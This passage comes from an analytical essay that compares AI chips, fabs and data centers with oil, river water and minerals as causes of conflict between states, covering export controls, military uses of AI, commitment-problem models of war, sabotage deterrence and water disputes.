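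Much of this dispute is about profit. A company retires a working chip when a newer one would earn more from the same electricity. A country that can't buy newer chips has no reason to throw out its old ones, so an embargo lengthens a chip's useful life.

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how useful old chips can still be. They built a cluster from 128 used V100s, a chip from 2018, and ran it for a year serving models of up to 70 billion parameters. To keep it reliable, they stress-tested the chips beforehand, discarded weak ones and installed 10 percent more than they needed. The drawback was that old chips use far more electricity per answer than new ones.

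Buyers who have alternatives will pay little for older AI chips. A V100 cost $10,000 new and $60 in March 2026. The price of an A100 fell 84 percent in almost six years, from $12,000 to $1,900. An analyst quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* expects a faster decline of 85 to 90 percent in three to four years.

Developers also stop using chips for the most demanding work before the chips break. For the V100 and later designs, Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training one of the ten largest models at the time.

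### Falling behind without losing chips

A country cut off from new AI chips falls behind mainly because its rival keeps buying them. Suppose two countries each start with 100 units of compute. One gets no new chips and loses 10 percent of its compute a year to chip failures. The other's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales.

| | Cut-off fleet | Rival fleet | Relative size |
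|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |
| After one year | 90 | 250 | 36 percent |
| After two years | 81 | 625 | 13 percent |

Even if no chips failed, the cut-off fleet would still be down to 16 percent after two years, so better maintenance would barely help. New supply would help a lot more. If the country made or smuggled enough chips to grow its fleet by half each year, it would keep 36 percent.

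Japan's planners expected their navy to fall from 70 to 30 percent of the US Navy's size in about three years. A fleet of AI chips cut off from new supply would fall behind by the same proportion in ten months.

### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought chips before new American controls took effect. After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia sold them slightly weakened chips that stayed within the limits. Its disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before Washington restricted those chips too in October 2023, according to congressional testimony by Allen. Capital Brief's *China AI startup stockpiled Nvidia chips before ban* reports that one start-up, 01.AI, bought enough chips to last 18 months.

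In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20 AI chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May. KrASIA reports that deliveries fell short because Washington stopped the sales in April, while Asia Times reports that at least a million arrived in time. Tom's Hardware reports in *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls* that executives expected their stocks to last until early 2026. Washington lifted the ban after three months, so that estimate was never tested.

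China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory supported Huawei's production through 2025, but by 2026 a shortage of memory was limiting its output. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million of these memory chips from Samsung in the month before the December 2024 controls, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Wccftech puts Samsung's total shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks, enough for about 1.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

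A working chipmaking tool produces new chips for a decade or more, long after a stock of finished chips has become obsolete. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 49 percent in early 2024, as buyers rushed to get older lithography machines around the time Dutch restrictions took effect. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can keep using those machines for years, provided it can get spare parts and servicing.

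### Model weights as stored compute

Nobody can store an idle hour of computing, but a developer can use that hour to train a model and keep the resulting weights. In that sense, weights store past compute. They do not wear out, and their owner can copy them for almost nothing.

A trained model's weights store the compute used in training, but running the model takes more. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while generating a token takes two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses as much compute as generating 45 trillion. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would use that much compute in 45 days, and it would need working chips to do so. The owner also cannot turn the weights back into compute for a different purpose.

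Stored weights also lose value quickly. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, matching a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take only about 3 percent as many two years later. A country expecting a cutoff would gain something by training or downloading models beforehand, but it would have to keep replacing them.

### Does a chip cutoff set a deadline?

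Speed is the best argument that it does. On the figures above, a country that stopped its rival's growth at once would keep its full relative strength, while one that waited two years would keep 13 percent. Japan needed to capture working oil wells, but a country cut off from chips could strike the fabs that supply its rival without capturing anything. Taiwan's silicon shield has also weakened, and SMIC's fabs on the mainland could keep making Huawei's chips after Taiwan's fabs had stopped.

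Unlike a navy without fuel, a fleet of chips has no date on which it stops working. It may even become more capable while falling behind its rivals. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a fleet reduced to 81 units after two years could do work that would have taken about 2,900 units at the start. An attack by China would also bring it no new supply, and would freeze the balance when China is already far behind. The cutoff is also partial, since China makes some chips and smuggles others. China can still negotiate with Washington, which so far has not demanded anything comparable to giving up an empire.

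China's behavior is also evidence against a deadline like the one Japan faced in 1941. Over four years of export controls, it has bought chips ahead of restrictions, smuggled them and invested in its own industry. In 2026 it held back imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought it had only months left.

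## Conversion into military power

Oil and AI chips differ in military convertibility, which is how directly and how fast a country can turn a resource into armed strength. Japan's leaders measured their oil supply by how many months it would last because their ships could not sail without it. No navy depends on AI chips in that way, so armed forces keep working when their country loses its supply of new chips.

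### Fuel, steel and diamonds

The owner of a resource can convert it into military power by using it directly in its armed forces, making weapons from it, or selling it to buy weapons. Fuel is the clearest case of direct use. After Allied bombers attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants in 1944, the plants' output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. German factories were building fighter aircraft in record numbers that autumn, but many of them had no fuel.

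Iron has to be made into steel and then into weapons, so a country that seizes an iron mine may wait a year or more for extra tanks. The delay also gives an enemy time to interfere and the mine's previous owner time to find a substitute. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before World War I, and that a British blockade cut off this supply to Germany, which needed nitrates for explosives. Germany fought on for four years because its chemists had learned to make nitrates from the nitrogen in air.

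Diamonds are little use in battle, but they paid for UNITA's weapons in Angola. Turning a resource into weapons this way depends on others being willing to trade. The UN Security Council banned arms sales to UNITA in 1993 and purchases of its diamonds in 1998, which made it more expensive for UNITA both to buy weapons and to sell diamonds.

Both oil and compute can be converted into military power in all three ways. A government can use its chips to run a cyberattack or design weapons, or it can rent them out for money.

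### Why states might fight over oil and not over forests

*Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) used convertibility to explain a pattern in Arthur Westing's list of twelve twentieth-century conflicts over resources. Ten of them involved oil or minerals. Five involved renewable resources such as cropland and fish, and only two of those five involved neither oil nor minerals: the 1969 Soccer War between El Salvador and Honduras, and the nearly bloodless Cod War between Britain and Iceland.

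Homer-Dixon argued that states fight more over oil and minerals because these are "more directly converted into state power" than farmland, fish or forests. Oil and coal fuel factories and armies, and ores go into tanks and ships. A captured forest may also make a state richer, but more slowly and less certainly.

Homer-Dixon's other reason was that the countries most dependent on renewable resources tend to be poor and therefore less able to attack anyone. That could produce the pattern in Westing's list even if convertibility made no difference. The list also contains only conflicts, so it cannot show how often states wanted a neighbor's oil but did not fight for it.

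How easily a resource converts into military power also depends on the war a country expects. In August 1939 Hitler said that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out as in the previous war. For a country that fears a blockade, cropland is a military resource. Homer-Dixon thought river water was the renewable resource most likely to cause a war between states, because people cannot survive without it. Water would rank low on convertibility, so how much people need a resource must matter separately.

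### Resources that help a state take more

A resource is most dangerous when conquering it makes the next conquest easier. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if possessing it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. States compete harder for such resources because each loss makes further losses more likely.

How cumulative a resource is depends on how much it adds to a conqueror's military power, minus the cost of extracting it and policing the territory. If the cost exceeds the benefit, conquest weakens the conqueror. Van Evera uses the term "transfer discount" for the gap between the power a resource gives its present owner and the power it would give a conqueror.

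The discount was fairly low for European industry in World War II. After paying for the occupation, Germany extracted an average of 33 percent of prewar national output from its main conquests in western and central Europe. It mobilized 52 percent of its own, so the conquered economies provided almost two-thirds as much, relative to their size, as Germany's did. Three of the ten armored divisions that led the attack on France in 1940 used captured Czech vehicles.

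Van Evera thinks such gains are much rarer now. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an attacker no matter how much territory it has taken. Occupiers would also struggle to run a modern economy, because preventing organized resistance would mean restricting the computers and foreign contacts that make people productive. China's growth since the book came out in 1999 is evidence against part of this argument, since its government has combined censorship with advanced industry. But most Chinese engineers work willingly, and an army occupying Taiwan could not count on Taiwanese engineers to do the same.

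Compute seized by force adds little to a state's ability to take or defend other resources. A captured fab could cost more to guard and repair than it produced. Chips in a captured data center would lose less of their value, because they run the same programs for anyone who has electricity and can bypass the owner's locks.

Compute is much more cumulative for the owner who built it than for a rival who seizes it. Companies sell the output of their chips, buy more chips with the money, and use AI to improve AI. A rival therefore has little reason to seize the chips but some reason to stop their owner from using them. Van Evera notes that states also destroy cumulative resources they cannot control, as the Allies did when they bombed German industry.

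Ding and Dafoe object that the concept of a cumulative resource is too broad, because states can trade almost any valuable resource for others. A state can sell wheat and buy rifles, for example. The concept is therefore more useful for comparing resources by degree than for sorting them into cumulative and noncumulative ones.

### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe propose a narrower test, meant to tell governments which goods and technologies need attention from the top:

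strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, so companies and separate branches of the military will not handle it well on their own. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality favors one country over its rivals.

The factors multiply, so a low score on any one of them keeps the total low. An asset that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a strategic level of only 0.08. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special policy. ITER, a fusion project shared by 35 countries, is important and hard for any company to match, but all its members will receive the results.

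Externalities can come from high barriers to entry, as with aircraft engines, which take decades of experience to make well. They can also come from benefits that spread through an economy, as with railroads, or from dependence on a few suppliers, as with nitrates. AI has all three. Ding and Dafoe considered the spread of benefits the most important and thought the policy debate focused too much on dependence on chips. They also warned that American controls on chipmaking tools could shift sales to European and Japanese competitors. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls, which reduced that danger but left Chinese toolmakers with a larger protected market.

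The formula measures which assets a government should look after, not which ones it would fight over. Ding and Dafoe say nuclear weapons may score low because governments already take full responsibility for them, yet states clearly care about a rival's nuclear weapons. The factors also have no units, so two analysts could score the same chip very differently.

### From chips to the battlefield

Compute becomes military power in four steps, and most of the computing happens in the early ones. A developer first needs chips that are installed and powered, and then uses them to train a general model. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

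Engineers next adapt the model. They may train it further on radar or sonar data, connect it to military databases, move it to computers cut off from the internet, or shrink it to fit on a drone. This usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model, but it requires secret data and a lot of testing. Finally, a military unit has to use the system, which requires soldiers who know how it fails, commanders who trust it and a network that keeps working when jammed.

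An army can avoid training a model by using someone else's. In October 2025 Reuters reported that procurement notices and patents showed the Chinese military and its suppliers using models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights for anyone to download. Some of the same institutions were still looking for Nvidia chips. A country with few chips can therefore field AI that it could not have trained, though the model will usually be weaker than those of the leading companies.

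### What armed forces use AI for

The American military's best-known AI system is Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to pick out possible targets. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using it could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

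The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for the war with Iran. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also hit large numbers at the start of earlier wars, so the total does not show how many strikes depended on AI.

Such work needs little compute. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model with 100 billion parameters to read a million reports a day, each 2,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which about a dozen H100s can do in a day. Video and long chains of reasoning take far more, but even a thousand times as much compute would require only about an eighth of the 100,000 chips that OpenAI's Abilene site had in December 2025.

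Drones need even less compute. Jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot in the last few hundred meters, and an onboard computer can then steer the drone to its target. A 2025 CSIS study estimated that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. That year the Pentagon paid for 33,000 such guidance kits for Ukraine. If each kit performs 2 trillion operations a second, a typical speed for a small board, together they are about as fast as 33 H100s.

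Extra compute converts most directly into military power through cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organizations that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. They succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, but later models are much better at hacking. If one chip can run ten such agents, 100,000 chips can run a million, and operators can switch the chips from civilian work within hours. The group needed no chips of its own because it used an American company's service.

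Armed forces do not publish how much compute they use, but their spending suggests it is a small share of the total. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined limit of $800 million is less than 0.4 percent of what Amazon alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. A government at war could take over civilian chips long before it ran short of compute, as governments once requisitioned merchant ships.

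### Delay and organization

A military can also own a technology and fail to use it. Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. Days after the Second World War began, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but nobody sent up fighters. Britain had connected its radar stations to a single system that told fighter pilots where to go. Ding and Dafoe use the case to show how rivalry between services can waste a technology that would benefit all of them.

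The Pentagon had a similar problem with software. By the mid-1980s, its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to impose a common language, Ada, but the office in charge never had more than $7 million a year, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on shared standards. Meanwhile, commercial software improved faster.

The Pentagon's AI system Maven began in 2017 and had a little over 20,000 users by 2025, in a military with more than a million people on active duty. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in under three years. Ding and Dafoe expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. That now looks too slow for civilian use but may be closer to the truth for armies. Ukraine, with an invading army on its territory, has adopted AI much faster than the Pentagon.

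Private ownership can also make it harder for a state to turn compute into military power. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The military got up to six months to switch, which suggests that a model is hard to replace once other systems depend on it.

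Physical supplies also limit how much military power an army can get from AI compute. A program that finds ten times as many targets is of little use to an army that has run out of missiles.

### When a rival's growth can cause a war

A slow conversion gives rivals time to react, possibly by attacking first. Fearon described this as a commitment problem. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, because the rival cannot credibly promise to hold back later.

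Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which that chance will rise, and *d* the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. By fighting now, the declining state can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least what it could win by force, which leaves the declining state 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). A state that cares almost as much about the future as about the present will fight if

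Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting the shift happen, and the right side is what the war destroys. The present balance of power, *p*, cancels out.

If war destroys 20 percent of the benefits, the declining state fights only if the rising state's chance of winning will go up by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose that chance will rise from 40 to 70 percent. The declining state can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the benefits by fighting now and 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 by waiting, so it fights. If the chance will rise only to 60 percent, the declining state would get 0.52 by waiting, so there is peace. If war destroys half the benefits or more, no shift is large enough to make it fight.

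Speed matters because the rising state can offer everything it has while the shift is under way. The table assumes a steady shift and a state that values each year's benefits 5 percent less than the previous year's. Fighting now is worth 48 in every row.

| Time the shift takes | Value of waiting if the rival's chance of winning rises from 40 to 70 percent | Value of waiting if it rises from 40 to 100 percent |
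|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 (fight) | 24 (fight) |
| 2 years | 49 (wait) | 28 (fight) |
| 5 years | 57 (wait) | 38 (fight) |
| 10 years | 66 (wait) | 52 (wait) |

A moderate shift is dangerous only if it takes about a year, while a decisive one is dangerous even if it takes five.

Some prizes seem impossible to share, and sole control of the world's most powerful AI might be one. Powell argues that such prizes create another commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Two states could avoid the damage of war by drawing lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

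Van Evera finds that fear of decline helped cause many wars. The German chancellor later recalled that in 1914 the military's view was that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years". But when the United States' nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was shrinking in the early 1950s, neither Truman nor Eisenhower attacked, although some officials and commentators called for war.

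### Applying the condition to AI

Between nuclear powers, *d* is probably well above a half, so Powell's condition would rule out a deliberate all-out war. The exception would be an AI that could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, or shoot them down, because it would both lower *d* for the country that had it and raise that country's chance of winning.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming strike possible. He points out that nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. He worries more that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, would help small groups make biological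 weapons.

Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders who believe a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack even if that belief is wrong.

A promise of restraint would also be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in the same collection that military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognizable.

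China is the declining side in compute because the American share is growing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that even a rising state may choose war if stronger states limit its ability to invest and grow, and they use the origins of World War II as an example. American chip controls limit China in this way, but only in one sector, and China can still trade and invest in most others.

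### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state loses far less through sabotage than through war, so a much smaller shift in power could provoke sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is about AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. It predicts that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating AI, and calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

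A state would first use spies or hackers to secretly sabotage a rival's training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Each side would expect this from the other and so would not try for a monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such a standoff would slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff would need several conditions to hold at once. Each side would need clear limits that the other could monitor, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, and the means and will to carry out its threat. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival government to observe and sabotage their work.

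AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Recent experience supports this, since outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models even though Anthropic works in an open society. A state that cannot see its rival's progress may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

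Other critics doubt the threat itself. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was an early critique. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three says that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the scheme.

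*Against racing to AGI* describes how the standoff could become more dangerous over time. If AI makes computer networks very secure, quiet sabotage will stop working. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and any use of them could start a war between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a lasting advantage, so governments should prepare for sabotage and try to make the standoff stable. Their prediction that states would attempt sabotage is more convincing than their hope that the threat would keep the peace. A state that fights in Powell's model secures its share for good, whereas sabotage only gains time, because the victim can repair the damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium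 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A state relying on sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that now expected attacks.

The precedents also involve stronger states attacking weaker ones that had no nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers show that drones can disable such sites, but Iran was already at war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should put less effort into winning or slowing the AI race and more into making its AI industry and armed forces resilient enough to survive whatever a rival develops.

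### How fast AI would have to improve

If armies adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity, power would take decades to shift. Even a decisive advantage would then fail Powell's test, because on the figures above, a shift that takes ten years is already too slow.

Fast progress does not meet the condition if rivals can copy it. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of only about 15 months. That lead brings little military advantage if an army needs five years to field a new system, because the rival will have a similar model before the leader's soldiers are using theirs. It matters more in cyber operations, where fielding a new model can take days.

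The condition is easiest to meet if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. When efficiency improves sixfold a year, a 15-month lead makes the leader about ten times as efficient as its rival. If the leader made two years of progress each year and kept its methods secret, the same lead would make it almost 90 times as efficient. The leader's AI might also redesign weapons and factories, which would shorten the delay in fielding new weapons. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, expected AI to be capable of most valuable computer-based work by 2027. On that view, a large shift within a year or two is a serious possibility.

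Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster and more open race could be safer, because the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. They are partly describing different causes of war. A shorter period of uncertainty would give states less time to misjudge each other's strength, but power would also shift over fewer years, which makes the commitment problem worse.

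Governments will act on their own estimates of how quickly power will shift, and Van Evera finds that they have often overestimated the speed. A leader who believes the most confident AI companies could conclude that there is a year left to act, even if the country's generals know that a new system takes five years to reach the troops.

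## The full profiles compared: oil, water, minerals and compute

A resource that converts quickly into military power is dangerous mainly if a rival can also seize it, cut it off or destroy it. No single property therefore decides how prone a resource is to conflict, so it helps to compare all seven together.

### How the ratings work

- Concentration: high if one force could guard a typical site, low if output comes from places scattered across a province or river basin.
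- Lootability: high if small unskilled teams can both obtain the resource and carry it off to sell, medium if they can do only one of these, low if they can do neither.
- Obstructability: high if one attack at one point can stop most of a site's output, medium if that takes repeated attacks or a huge structure, low if sellers can easily go around the blockage.
- Territorial fixity: high if replacing the source elsewhere takes four years or more, medium if it takes months to four years, low if it takes weeks.
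- Substitutability: high if most users can switch within a year at little loss, medium if they can switch partly or slowly, low if most would still be short after five years.
- Storability: high if the product keeps most of its usefulness for five years, medium if it lasts but loses a lot, low if nobody can store it. For a plant, the product is whatever the plant makes.
- Military convertibility: high if armed forces can use the resource directly within weeks, medium if someone must first sell it or build something with it, or if it quickly helps only some operations, low if it takes several such steps.

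| | Concentration | Lootability | Obstructability | Fixity | Substitutability | Storability | Military convertibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | High: compact fields | Low: needs wells | High: one pipe or plant | High: geology | Medium: electric cars, slowly | High: keeps in tanks | High: fuel |
| River water | Low: whole basins | Medium: easy to draw, too heavy to sell | Medium: takes a large dam | High: follows its bed | Low: crops need it | Medium: evaporates | Low: works through farming |
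| Riverbed diamonds | Low: scattered gravel | High: shovel and sieve | Low: fit in a pocket | High: geology | High: buyers can do without | High: never spoil | Medium: buy weapons |
| Coltan | Medium: clustered pits | High: shovel and sack | Medium: needs roads | High: geology | Medium: other capacitors | High: never spoils | Medium: buys weapons |
| Rare earths | High: few refineries | Medium: simple mines, complex refining | High: a refinery is one plant | Medium: new plants take years | Medium: weaker magnets | High: keep for years | Medium: missile magnets |
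| AI chips | Medium: few makers, many sites | Medium: easy to carry, hard to make | Low: travel by air | Low: move in weeks | Medium: partial after four years | Medium: last but fall behind | Medium: quick only for hacking |
| Fabs | High: a few plants | Low: huge machines | High: minutes without power | High: four to five years | Low: one company leads | Medium: same as chips | Low: chips, then models, then weapons |
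| Data centers | High: one fenced site | Low: only the chips move | High: drones or power loss | Medium: months to years | Medium: training is hard to move | Low: idle hours are lost | Medium: quick only for hacking |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. A high rating doesn't always mean more danger, since a resource that rates high for substitutes gives a rival less leverage.

### How the properties combine

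Adding up the ratings would be misleading because one property can cancel another. A fixed asset, for example, tempts an invader only if it works after capture. Suppose again that a country's fabs are worth 10, an invader has a 60 percent chance of taking them, and the war costs the invader 3. The invader breaks even if it can use half of the fabs' value (0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3). Kuwait's oil fields, which recovered within two years of the Iraqi retreat, would meet that threshold, but a fab without its foreign suppliers probably would not.

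When supply is cut off, a lack of substitutes hurts users only if their stocks run out before they find a replacement. The shortage then lasts from the time stocks run out until the replacement arrives. After the 2019 attack, Saudi Arabia needed 11 days to restore production and had enough oil in storage to cover 33 days. A Chinese company with a year's supply of AI chips that had to wait five years for equally good domestic ones would be short for four years.

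Lootability and concentration often don't occur together, because deposits that people can mine with shovels are usually scattered, while a rich deposit in one place usually takes heavy equipment to mine.

Some rare earths fall in between. In late 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force in northern Myanmar, captured an area that produces roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths. Miners there pump a chemical solution into the hillsides and collect what drains out. This is simple enough to continue under rebel rule, and the rebels earned an income by taxing the exports. But the material is refined in China, which gave China leverage over the rebels. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had threatened to stop buying unless they gave up their attempt to take the town of Bhamo.

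Obstructability, finally, makes a site a likely target only for an attacker that can do without it, as Iran could do without Amazon's servers.

### The likeliest conflict for each resource

| Resource | Likeliest form of conflict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Capture, denial or civil war | Works after capture, but one attack can stop it |
| River water | Supply coercion | The upstream country controls the flow |
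| Riverbed diamonds | Civil war finance | Rebels can dig and sell them |
| Coltan | Civil war finance | Armed groups can tax the pits |
| Rare earths | Supply coercion | One country refines most of them |
| AI chips | Supply coercion and smuggling | Few sellers, and easy to carry |
| Fabs | Denial | Hard to replace and of little use to a captor |
| Data centers | Denial | Easy to hit, and the owner can lock out a captor |

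Even the form of conflict a resource is most prone to may be unlikely. Oil suits capture better than anything else in the table, yet Meierding found that countries have rarely fought each other for it. The three parts of compute differ from one another about as much as oil differs from diamonds, and none of them suits capture. AI chips are likely to be smuggled only because a government forbids some sales. Without export controls, a chip would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore, and nobody would need to smuggle it.

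### Why countries rarely fight over rivers

River water is a hard test for the list of factors that make a scarce resource prone to conflict. People cannot live without water, and crops have no substitute for it. The world has 313 river and lake basins that cross international borders, and 52 percent of its people live in them (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023, *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation Over the World's International Freshwater Resources*). If need and a lack of substitutes were enough to cause wars, wars over water would be common.

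Aaron Wolf's research group at Oregon State University checked this by collecting every reported dealing between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, rates each one from −7 (a declared war over water) to +7 (two countries voluntarily becoming one). Of the 1,831 events, 67 percent were cooperative, 28 percent were conflictive and the rest were neutral. They included 157 treaties and 37 military acts (21 of them extensive), but no declared war.

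The update by Caplan and colleagues covers 6,400 interactions up to 2008, of which 77 percent were cooperative and 19 percent involved conflict. They apparently counted each pair of countries separately. Counted that way, the older data were 78 percent cooperative, so little had changed overall. However, they report a slight rise in conflict since 2000, mostly over water quantity and dams that one country builds alone.

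These percentages don't measure the risk of war. More than half of the events in the older data were only verbal, and a polite statement counts as one event, as does a battle. Caplan and colleagues add that some cooperation merely locks in an unequal arrangement. The absence of declared wars over half a century is stronger evidence about the risk of war than the ratio of friendly to unfriendly events.

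Yoffe and colleagues also left out attacks on water systems and the use of water as a weapon. The Pacific Institute, a California research organization, includes both, along with violence inside countries. Its *Water Conflict Chronology 2025 Update* (Shimabuku, Gleick and colleagues, 2025) counts 420 violent events in 2024, up from 355 in 2023 and 21 in 2010. Part of the long-term rise may come from better reporting, as *Water, Conflict, and Peace* points out.

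In 2024, water triggered 152 of the events and was used as a weapon in 24, and water systems were damaged or attacked in 276. Some events are counted twice. About 63 percent of the violence took place within countries. Much of the rest occurred in wars that began over something else, including Russia's attacks on Ukraine's water supplies and largest dam. In 1993 Peter Gleick, the institute's co-founder, predicted in *Water and Conflict* that water systems would increasingly become both objectives of military action and instruments of war. Armies have attacked water systems far more often than they have gone to war to possess them, and so far the same is true of data centers in the Gulf.

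### When a river might cause a war

Several researchers have tried to specify when water is likely to cause conflict. Ehrlich, Gleick and Conca (2000), in *Resources and Environmental Degradation as Sources of Conflict*, give four factors that apply to any resource: how scarce it is, how far two or more groups share it, how strong those groups are relative to each other, and how easily they can find alternatives. Only the last is among the seven properties. Relative strength describes the rivals, not the resource, and it matters because weak countries rarely attack strong ones. Ehrlich and colleagues also expect evenly matched countries to negotiate more often.

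In the Globe and Mail column *The Myth of Global Water Wars*, Homer-Dixon set narrower conditions for war over rivers. War is likely only if the downstream country depends heavily on the river, the upstream country can restrict the flow, the two have a history of hostility, and the downstream country is much stronger. An upstream country doesn't need to fight for water because it can keep it, and a weak downstream country would lose.

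South Africa and Lesotho come close to meeting these conditions. South Africa spent thirty years trying in vain to get Lesotho to divert mountain water to it. In 1986 it backed a successful coup there, and within months the new government agreed to a huge water project. South Africa said it acted because Lesotho had sheltered guerrillas of the African National Congress. Homer-Dixon accepts that this was a key motive but thinks water was probably another.

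The column's clearest example was the Nile, where Egypt is downstream, dependent and strong. Yet Egypt did not attack when Ethiopia filled its reservoir on the Blue Nile. Egypt had reasons for restraint: it had a reserve in Lake Nasser, and destroying the dam once the reservoir was full would have flooded Sudan. The conditions seem to identify where a water war is possible rather than where one is likely.

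### The Indus since 2025

The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty gave India the basin's three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 percent of the water. The two countries kept to it through three wars. According to Wolf, treaty payments continued even during hostilities.

On April 23, 2025, India suspended the treaty after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May India reportedly restricted the flow through two dams on the Chenab, one of the western rivers, and Pakistan warned it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The two countries fought for four days that month over the attack in Kashmir rather than the river.

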